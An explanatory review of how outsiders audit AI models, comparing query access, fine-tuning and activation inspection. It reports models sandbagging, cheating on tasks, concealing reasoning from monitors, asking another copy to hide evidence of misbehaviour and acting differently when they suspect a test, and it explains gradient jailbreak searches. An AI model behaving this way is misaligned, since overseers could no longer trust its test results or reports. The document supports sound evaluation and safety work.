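An outside tester who gets a refusal from a chatbot cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. Suppose a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses nine of the remaining ten. The tester sees one failure in 1,000, the same result as for a model with no filter that refused 999 of the requests. But if an attacker bypassed the filter, the first system would fail on about 100 requests in 1,000, assuming the model also refused nine in ten of the requests the filter had been blocking.

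Casper and colleagues are right that this matters, but the problem comes from what the company chooses to connect the tester to. The company can fix it without giving access to the model's internals by connecting the tester to the model and the filter separately. The tester would still only send inputs and read outputs.

A harms auditor often doesn't need to know which component caused a rejection, because the applicant suffers the same loss either way. The cause matters when someone has to fix the tool or take responsibility for it. Cen and Alur describe a hiring system that sorts applicants into job categories, scores them with a different algorithm for each category and then applies a cut-off. If the system rejects more women, the fault could lie at any of these stages, and a different company may have supplied each one.

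### Results that depend on the tester's choices

Casper and colleagues also warn that how a tester designs the inputs can bias the results. Harms auditors have since produced much of the evidence for this. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models résumés with simple instructions that included a warning against bias. The four open models they tested this way showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one of the models, Mistral Small 24B, rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

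Three commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the added details described Meta. The gaps disappeared when the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, and came back when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who tried only one of these set-ups could have passed or failed the same model, depending on the set-up.

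Test results also depend on how a prompt signals a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, a 2026 medical audit, cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who sent models 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals for the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways. The size and even the direction of the measured bias varied with the signal. A name can suggest social class as well as race, so a paired test shows the effect of the name but leaves some doubt about which association caused it.

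Some choices seem to matter less than one might fear. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests containing applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the applicant's name. They asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, ratings were about 0.05 points higher for Black names on a five-point scale, the same direction that Gao and colleagues found for most newer models.

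Being first on the list moved a candidate up by 0.11 places on average. That was about twice the largest demographic effect on the rankings, although the difference between the two effects may have been due to chance. Two rewordings of the instructions had no measurable effect. One of them produced a raw difference of 0.32 between Black and white names, but the two sets of names had appeared on different applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when Vohra and Ravikiran accounted for this.

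They also planted bias to check that their test could find it. The test measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. This check is useful for any audit that reports no bias, because it shows how large a gap the audit could have missed.

Harms auditors probably worry about this objection most, since they are often looking for gaps of a few percentage points. But it also applies outside black-box testing, because a tester who reads a model's activations still has to choose the inputs that produce them. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several question formats, planting a known bias and checking that every group received the same applications, none of which requires access to the model's internals.

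### Unreliable explanations and hidden causes

A rejected applicant may want to know why, and European law sometimes gives people a right to an explanation. The simplest black-box way to get one is to ask the model. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' stated reasons often do not match how they reached their answers.

Karvonen and Marks found that, in one set-up, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They examined the model's reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision changed when they changed only the signal of race or sex. The reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so an auditor who read it would have found nothing wrong with any single decision.

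But the researchers discovered the problem with a paired test, itself a black-box method. If an auditor changes one word, holds everything else fixed and repeatedly gets a different decision, the word caused the difference for that application. Casper and colleagues say that black-box explanation methods may not reliably identify such causal links. That criticism is fair for methods that guess which parts of an input mattered, but it applies less to a controlled test of one detail the auditor chose in advance. The test still doesn't show how the model used the word, and it can't reveal the influence of a detail that nobody thought to vary.

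Finding out why a system behaves as it does is harder still. Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity on Meta's careers page had caused the gaps. The gaps remained when they removed it, so they could reject that explanation, but their queries did not reveal another. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in the later stages of training reversed the bias between 2023 and 2024. Their results fit that explanation, but they could not test it with only the models' answers.

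Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows only which inputs went wrong can do little except train the model on those examples, which may leave the underlying fault in place. Cen and Alur largely agree that a company does not learn what to repair from failing an audit. Harms auditors have this problem as much as frontier testers do, but they may not need a model's weights to solve it, as with the health score.

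### Companies that answer auditors differently

Black-box audits show how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor and the public are using the same system. Cen and Alur write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behavior, but they also list manipulation by the company as an open problem. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) defines audit manipulation as a platform deliberately changing its answers to a regulator without changing them for other users. Auditors often make themselves recognizable by announcing themselves, using an account or connection that the company set up for them, or sending hundreds of near-identical résumés in a row.

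Something close to this happened with Meta's Ad Library, a public, searchable archive of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters investigation of how Meta responded when Japanese regulators began looking for scam advertisements. Meta worked out which keywords and celebrity names the regulators were using, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that came up. Internal documents show that the company wanted the advertisements to be "not findable", according to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). Carrier Management's version of the report (2025) quotes a former Meta fraud investigator who called the practice "regulatory theater". Meta's spokesperson replied that there was nothing misleading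 about removing scam advertisements from the library.

A company can submit an unusual version of a model for testing. In April 2025 LMArena, which ranks models by having people compare their answers, said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human judges and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's name did include the word "Experimental", so Meta had not completely hidden the difference.

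A company needs to change very few answers to pass a fairness test. Suppose an auditor sends 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and will accept a gap of up to 5 percentage points in selection rates. The tool's real gap is 6 points. Each time the company turns a "no" into a "yes" for the disadvantaged group, that group's rate rises by 1/200, or half a point. Two changed answers are enough to pass. Godinot and colleagues give the general rule:

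changed answers needed ≥ (real gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

If only 40 of the 400 applications came from the smaller group, one changed answer would do.

The auditor can include some questions whose true answers it knows, perhaps from using the public service. But if the company changes two of 400 answers, and fails to recognise four of the auditor's five known-answer questions, the auditor has only about a 2% chance of detecting a change.

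Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the company which answers the auditor checks. The company answers a larger set of, say, 2,000 applications and commits to its answers. The auditor then reads 400 of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching database entries without revealing which ones, so the company can't adjust only those 400. If the 2,000 applications are split evenly between the groups, the company would have to change ten answers to reduce the gap by one point. The auditor's 400 might still show too large a gap by chance, so a company that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to change many more. In calculations for three datasets, the method often roughly doubled the chance of catching the company. The chance stayed very small for a dataset in which the smaller group made up about 8% of the cases, even with 50 known answers.

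This method hides which applications the auditor will read, but the company still knows that all 2,000 belong to an audit. It could run a fairer model on the whole set and keep using the old one for real applicants. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with only the company's audit connection cannot detect a manipulation that meets the fairness threshold, however many questions the auditor asks. The answers are fair and consistent with one another, and the auditor has nothing else to compare them with.

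The paper's remedy is to compare the company's answers with a second source that the company does not control, or at least does not know the auditor is using, such as the service that ordinary users see. The two sources need not match perfectly. Suppose the auditor can correctly match 94.2% of cases between them, the accuracy in one of the paper's experiments. In 127 checks, an honest company would then produce about seven mismatches, and a company that had altered 10% of the answers would produce about 19. In the experiment, 127 checks out of 750 queries caught the manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor has to measure the matching accuracy independently, because a company that supplied the figure could understate it and pass off altered answers as matching errors.

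An auditor can also compare the company's answers with a private set of cases whose correct outcomes are known. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that this works only while the set stays private. If the company knows what the auditor expects, it can choose answers that are both fair and believable. Reusing old questions after the audit has a similar weakness. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) analyses the possibility that a company switches to a less fair model that still gives the original answers to every question the auditor asked. The auditor would have to ask new questions to notice the switch.

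Harms auditors can avoid some of this by not announcing themselves. In a sock puppet audit, the auditor's software poses as ordinary users, which makes it harder for the company to single out the auditor for different treatment. This works for a public website but is difficult for a hiring tool that only employers can use. A difference between two sets of answers also does not prove bad faith, because companies often change their systems. Godinot and colleagues note that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a study of political polarisation in 2020.

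A tester who examines a frontier model before release has no public version to compare it with. The company may supply an early version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or change the model after the test. The tester can keep some questions private and ask the released model those questions through an ordinary account, but by then people are already using it.

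## Tests on models with filters removed or further training added

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), the model refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are short programs that show how to use a security flaw. A tester with an ordinary account would therefore see little of what the model can do. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

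Refusals also make a test score hard to interpret. Suppose a tester sets 100 tasks, and the model refuses 60 and solves 30 of the other 40. The score is 30%, but the model might be able to solve between 30 and 90 tasks. The tester can't assume that the 75% success rate on attempted tasks would hold for the rest, because the model probably refused the most dangerous ones, and those may also be the hardest. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks testers to report how many results refusals affected. That number shows readers how wide the range is, but testers need a version of the model that attempts the tasks to narrow it.

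### Filters off and refusals off

Testing the released product shows what a user, or an attacker with an ordinary account, can get from it, while testing without safeguards shows what the model could do if someone bypassed them or stole the weights. The results support different claims, and OpenAI's playbook calls for every report to state which claim it tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of test on Claude Opus 5.5: the company used a helpful-only variant to measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, and it separately assessed how well its cyber safeguards resisted attack.

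Testers can see how much protection each safeguard provides by turning off the filters and then switching to a version not trained to refuse. If a model solves 5 of 100 cyberattack tasks as released, 15 with the filters off, and 60 in the version without refusal training, most of the protection comes from the refusal training. The comparison is approximate because the two versions were trained differently and may differ in ways besides refusal.

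Even a model that never refuses may score below its real ability if the tester's tools or budget are limited. In AISI's simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the surrounding software condensed earlier work and kept the important parts available to the model.

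OpenAI's playbook suggests reporting the expected cost of each success alongside the success rate. If an attempt costs $50 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $1,000 on average. Many criminals could afford that, so the 5% rate alone could understate the risk.

### What the raw chain of thought adds

A model may give a wrong answer because it can't do the task, because it is avoiding the task without saying so, or because it is underperforming on purpose. The raw chain of thought can help a tester tell these apart. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo Research have used its models' reasoning traces in their tests since GPT-5.

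Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) shows the benefit of reading a model's reasoning. Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might cause the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, which on its own would suggest that it wasn't sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, the reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. The model may have answered honestly partly because it suspected a test.

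Evidence from a model's chain of thought may be getting weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI provoked this behaviour, so the finding does not show that Astra sandbags in ordinary use. But a tester who sees innocent-looking reasoning beside a poor score now has less reason to believe that the score reflects a real limit.

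### Further training as a stress test

Searching for inputs that bring out a model's worst behaviour can only give a minimum for how bad that behaviour gets, because the search may miss an input that brings out something worse. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, investigated whether modifying the model gives a better estimate. They applied eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge to a small open model, Meta's Llama 3 8B. They saved eight copies of the model while applying each method and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65.

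Che and colleagues then ran 11 tests on each copy to see how much of the knowledge would come back. Five searched for inputs that would draw it out. The other six changed the model's activations or weights, in several cases through fine-tuning. The researchers measured the result by the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. The copy that best balanced losing biology knowledge with keeping general ability scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The most effective input test raised that score only to 28%, so a tester with black-box access would reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The most effective modification to the model raised the score to 66%.

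The other removal methods did little better. On the best copy from each of the eight methods, no input test produced a score above 39%, while modifying the copies brought seven of them to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but it had also lost much of its ability to write fluently.

People who want to misuse a closed model usually can't modify it, so the experiment matters for closed models only if fine-tuning also predicts what an undiscovered prompt might do. Che and colleagues found that the stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input test on 64 of the 65 copies. As a harder check, AISI contributed a private input test that the other researchers could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 copies.

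Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate of the worst case in most of these experiments, but not a guaranteed maximum. Using both kinds of test also predicted the worst input result somewhat better than using input tests alone (the correlation was 0.83 rather than 0.77). Nine models trained to refuse harmful requests gave broadly similar results. But all of these models derive from the same small one, and the pattern may not hold for a frontier model hundreds of times larger.

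### Abilities that a model hides

A model may score higher after fine-tuning because the training revealed an ability it already had or because the training taught it something new. In the biology experiment, the training material included some biology papers, so a little of the recovered knowledge could have come from them.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers could therefore measure the hidden ability by supplying the password, then see how much of it a tester could recover without one.

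Fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. The models recovered less when the demonstrations were often wrong, however many the researchers used. This could make it hard to test abilities beyond those of human experts, since nobody may be able to write a good demonstration. Training by trial and error still recovered most of the ability when the researchers could recognise a good answer and had passable examples to start from.

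Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models had hidden abilities, whereas *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who didn't know could tell which models did. A red team trained five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning that they underperformed on at least one test unless they received a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that the red team hoped would look suspicious. A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models.

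The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three honest models and missing a sandbagger. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct demonstration exposed the missed sandbagger, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

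One reason was that training sometimes improved honest models too. An honest model gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to believe it was sandbagging. The team also ran out of time to set up fine-tuning for tasks that involve tools, such as the capture-the-flag exercises on which the second sandbagger was hiding its ability. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration would have raised its score on those exercises by about 35 points.

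The password raised the same model's score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning brought out considerably more ability than the red team had hidden. A tester who attributed the whole increase from fine-tuning to sandbagging would have greatly overestimated the sandbagging. This error is serious if the tester wants to know whether the model is deceptive, but less so if they want to know what a malicious user could do with it, because someone who can fine-tune the model gets the higher ability either way.

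Training the models not to refuse restored none of the hidden performance of either sandbagger. An ability can therefore stay hidden even in a helpful-only version. This is the best argument in these experiments for giving testers fine-tuning access as well. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train their models on examples of the test tasks to remove possible sandbagging, without first trying to prove that it exists.

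These results come from one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round. The red team also built the underperformance directly into the models, as a dishonest developer might. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model underperforming in pursuit of its own goals could be harder to unlock than one with a password. The first kind might also be easier to catch, if it reasons about its plan in writing.

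### Three levels of access, and what testers receive

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information about it and time into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, chain of thought, helpful-only version, filters on or off, copies from different stages of training | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
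| 2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | Detailed account of how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
| 3 | Activations, gradients, training towards a goal of the tester's choice, the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the result |

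The 20 days come from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock and colleagues place ordinary fine-tuning at the middle level, with grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues counted it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer the middle level now, because a controlled connection to the model and confidentiality agreements would handle most of the security risk.

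Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time. Suppose a model picks a dangerous option in a multiple-choice question 2% of the time. A tester who can see token probabilities can read that rate from a single run, while one who can only sample answers needs about 750 of them to estimate it to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. But someone still has to design the tests and investigate odd results, and Charnock and colleagues note that testers usually need more time to use additional forms of access.

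Testers often get much less than 20 days. Apollo and AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of that time. A year later, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and described its evaluation as preliminary.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR fairly broad access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) reports that it could query the final model and a "railfree" version and read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its agent software, answered a questionnaire about risk and described incidents involving the model. METR does not list fine-tuning or activations as part of its access, so its access to the model was close to Charnock and colleagues' first level, although the incident information went beyond what that level requires.

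METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. It ended up with three very different figures:

| How METR counted attempts in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
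| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The way testers score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the tester drops those three tasks. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's time horizon if cheating counts as failure, but within it under the other two rules. In METR's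 test, dropping the attempts with cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Turning off refusals removes one reason for a misleadingly low score, and the raw reasoning can help a tester spot cheating, but neither shows whether the model would have solved the task honestly. To find that out, METR would have needed tasks that were harder to cheat on. It would also have needed longer tasks to measure a horizon of hundreds of hours. Cheating had affected an earlier measurement on a smaller scale. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to 6 once reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

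METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion was less independent than a measurement of its own would have been.

The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR also said that a future model with fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't determine whether that has happened, and that a tester would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

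METR's agreement with OpenAI also limited what METR could publish, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the test as formal oversight. Deeper access can make this problem worse. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

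### Do these tests overstate the risk?

Developers can fairly object that nobody outside the company uses the version without safeguards. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards tried to go beyond its authorised scope in 48% of OpenAI's tests. That figure could badly mislead a reader who took it for the rate in the released product. OpenAI's playbook also warns that testers who spend too much on an attack can overstate how likely or severe a problem is.

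The usual reply is that safeguards fail. AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Once such a pattern exists, the results of testing without safeguards become a much better guide to what an attacker can do.

Suppose one model can complete 40% of a set of harmful tasks and another can complete 1%, and each has safeguards that stop 99% of attempts. With those safeguards, the released products complete 0.4% and 0.01%. A tester who makes 200 attempts on the first product has a 45% chance of seeing no harmful result, so the two could easily look equally safe. But an attacker who defeats the safeguards can complete 40% of the tasks with the first model and only 1% with the second.

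Developers use these results to decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI strengthened its protections because GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability under the company's safety policy. Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin against attempts to bypass Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards, citing the model's capabilities.

Che and colleagues compare their method to structural engineering, where a building must withstand several times its normal load. The comparison works well for models with public weights, because anyone with the skill and equipment can fine-tune them. It is weaker for a closed model, where an attacker would have to steal the weights or use a fine-tuning service the company offers.

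## Inspection of activations and weights

Testers who prompt or fine-tune a model can judge it only by its output. With white-box access, they can also read the model's activations and change them to see the effect. Raw weights are hard to interpret directly, so testers mostly work with activations and gradients. To get these, they need either the weights or a developer willing to run the calculations for them.

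### Training a probe

A probe is a formula that estimates from a model's activations whether a concept is present, such as deception or the idea of being tested. To build one, an auditor writes pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, with only one prompt in each pair presenting it as a test. The auditor runs them all through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer and subtracts one average from the other:

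*d* = average on test prompts − average on ordinary prompts

Suppose the layer has two activations instead of thousands. They average (3, 1) on the test prompts and (1, 2) on the ordinary ones, so *d* = (2, −1). To score a new set of activations *h*, the auditor multiplies each number by its counterpart in *d* and adds the results:

score = *d* · *h* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂

The average test prompt scores 5 and the average ordinary prompt scores 0, so the auditor might set the threshold at 2.5. If a prompt that never mentions testing produces activations of (2.8, 1.2), it scores 4.4 and the probe flags it.

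A flag from a probe means only that the activations resemble those the auditor collected on test prompts. If those prompts were also more formal than the ones they were compared with, the probe may be detecting formality. An auditor can catch some of these mistakes by testing the probe on very different examples with known answers.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views, to explain what access to internals could add. An auditor may want to know whether a model treats users differently when they say they are conservative or liberal. An auditor limited to queries can only look for pandering in the model's answers, but one with access to activations can train a classifier on them to identify which kind of user is speaking. They argue that if the classifier can't tell, this is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way, because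 the model has nothing to base the pandering on.

The logic is sound, but auditors will rarely get that reassuring result, because the model has just processed the user's statement and its activations very likely keep some trace of it. If a classifier finds no trace, it may have been applied to the wrong layer or limited to patterns that are too simple. A successful classifier shows only that the activations contain information about the user's politics, which may not affect what the model does.

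*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. The text can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from context. With such a tool, a harms auditor might discover that a model still represented an applicant's sex after the name was deleted from the résumé. The auditor would still have to find out whether this affected the decision, and a paired test of two résumés might answer that with less work.

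### Changing an activation

An auditor can test whether a model uses a concept by changing the activations while the model runs, which researchers call steering. The simplest method subtracts some multiple of the probe's direction:

*h*(new) = *h* − *α* · *d*

With *α* = 0.5, the activations (2.8, 1.2) become (1.8, 1.7). Their score falls from 4.4 to 1.9, which is on the "ordinary" side of the threshold. The rest of the model then runs on the changed activations, and the auditor compares the new answer with the original one. If the model behaves worse with the idea of a test suppressed, that idea was probably helping to restrain its behaviour.

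Pushing activations in any direction can disturb a model, so the auditor also needs a control. Anthropic steered an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, then repeated the experiment with directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. It also kept each push to about a tenth of the average size of the activations in the model's middle layer, because stronger pushes would have produced more garbled or otherwise unusual output.

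### Searching for failures with gradients

To search with gradients, a tester picks an output that the model should never give and measures how unlikely the model considers it:

*L* = −log *p*(forbidden output | prompt)

The aim is to lower *L* by changing the prompt. If *e* is the list of numbers that stands for a token inside the model, the gradient of *L* with respect to *e* lets the tester estimate the effect of replacing that token with another:

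change in *L* ≈ (*e*new − *e*old) · gradient

Suppose the gradient at one position is (−0.4, 0.3). A replacement token that differs from the current one by (1, 0) should change *L* by −0.4, and one that differs by (0.5, −1) should change it by −0.5, so the tester tries the (0.5, −1) replacement first. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about a million possible single-token replacements. One gradient calculation is enough to rank them all roughly. The tester runs the model on the most promising few hundred, keeps the best and repeats.

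The ranking is rough because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a word is not a small change. Pixels can change gradually, which is why Casper and colleagues find that gradient attacks dominate on images but are less effective on text. Against language models, these attacks often produce prompts that look like gibberish, which a person or a black-box search would be very unlikely to find.

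Testers without access to a model's gradients can still use some gradient-based attacks, at least when a similar open model exists. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient search on an open model and reusing the resulting prompts on the closed models.

A tester with full access can also search for activations that cause a failure, without looking for a prompt that would produce them. This is easier because activations can take any value, and a model that withstands such an attack gives stronger assurance than one that withstands prompts. But some of the failures may not correspond to anything a user could type, so the result, as with fine-tuning, is a cautious estimate of the worst case.

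### The argument from evaluation awareness

In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model might have improved, or it might have recognised the tests, and Anthropic could not tell which from the model's answers alone. An Anthropic team therefore steered the model to make it less aware that it was being tested, as part of the audit before release. Researchers at Google DeepMind recount the episode in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

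In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, argued that outside testers need the same ability. Their main concern is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or possible only at extreme cost. A model that can deceive people and recognise tests could behave well until its release and differently afterwards. Testers who read the chain of thought will notice if the model writes that it may be being tested. But a model may detect a test without writing so, and safety training may make it better at concealing its reasoning. Apollo Research and AVERI think activations are harder to suppress through training than text, and conclude that testers should have access to both.

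They also ask for "steerable endpoints", which would let an outside tester apply a developer's own steering against evaluation awareness. More generally, they want outside testers to get access equivalent to what a company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. Apollo Research is one of the organisations that would benefit, but the principle is reasonable because an outsider with weaker tools cannot properly check the company's results.

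O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* also argues for deeper access, citing AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so the newer model was better at spotting tests but mentioned them less often.

However, the gap between 80% and 2.3% does not measure concealment, because a model that can usually identify a test might still work through one without representing it as a test. Someone has to look inside the model to find out whether it represents its situation as a test while it works on a task.

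### Editing the reasoning of o3

Apollo Research and AVERI first cite evidence from an Apollo project with OpenAI on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers measured how often the model took covert actions, in which it hides or misrepresents something relevant to its task. They edited its chain of thought to see whether reasoning about a test affected this rate. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed such reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it.

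The difference in starting rates would make sense if the researchers removed the reasoning from attempts that contained it and added it to attempts that did not. If so, o3 behaved about as badly with the suspicion removed from its reasoning as it did when its reasoning had never contained any.

This is good evidence that the written suspicion affected o3's behaviour, because the researchers changed the text itself. Even with the suspicion inserted, o3 still acted covertly in almost a fifth of cases. A test that a model recognises can therefore still reveal bad behaviour, but it will probably understate how common that behaviour is.

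The researchers needed to read the raw chain of thought, edit it and let the model continue from the edited version, but they did not need activations. Apollo Research is right that a standard black-box connection does not allow this, but a developer could allow it without revealing anything else about the model's internals. The o3 figures support giving testers reasoning they can edit, but they are little evidence of whether testers also need activations.

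### Reading awareness in Mythos Preview

The second piece of evidence does come from activations. Anthropic ran automated audits of Claude Mythos Preview using simulated conversations and tasks, excluding those that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then used an activation verbalizer, the part of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool that turns activations into a written description. A second part, the reconstructor, estimates the original activations from that description, and the researchers train the two parts together to make the estimates as accurate as possible. The training does not directly reward readable or true descriptions, although the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

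Anthropic applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies began. It checked whether the verbalizer's description mentioned a test, and whether the model's own text did.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Share of the model's turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Apollo Research compares the 6.5% of turns in which only the activations suggested awareness with the 0.8% in which only the text mentioned it. The shares are 6.8% and 1.1% if turns with both signs are included. A conversation can have many turns, and about 29% of conversations contained at least some awareness that the model did not put into words.

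Apollo Research attributes the figures to both probes and the verbalizer, but the count relies on the verbalizer. Anthropic did build a probe by subtracting average activations, as in the worked example, but found it somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. Both methods clearly flagged some of the same conversations, which made Anthropic more confident about those cases.

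To check whether the verbalizer mentions tests at random, Anthropic also ran it on 465 transcripts of programming work from its internal use of the model. It found signs of test awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. False alarms at that rate could not explain the 6.8% in the audits, but Anthropic warns that they may be more common in high-stakes conversations, which its audits often simulate.

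It is less clear whether the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Unspoken awareness was especially common in some scenarios, including ones where the model faced shutdown, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores on them. In another conversation, the model refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium and reasoned about nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's output described a safety evaluation. The model might well have refused in a real conversation too.

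Steering gives a more direct answer. In the early version of the model, Anthropic suppressed three directions related to recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. The model became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse and slightly more willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

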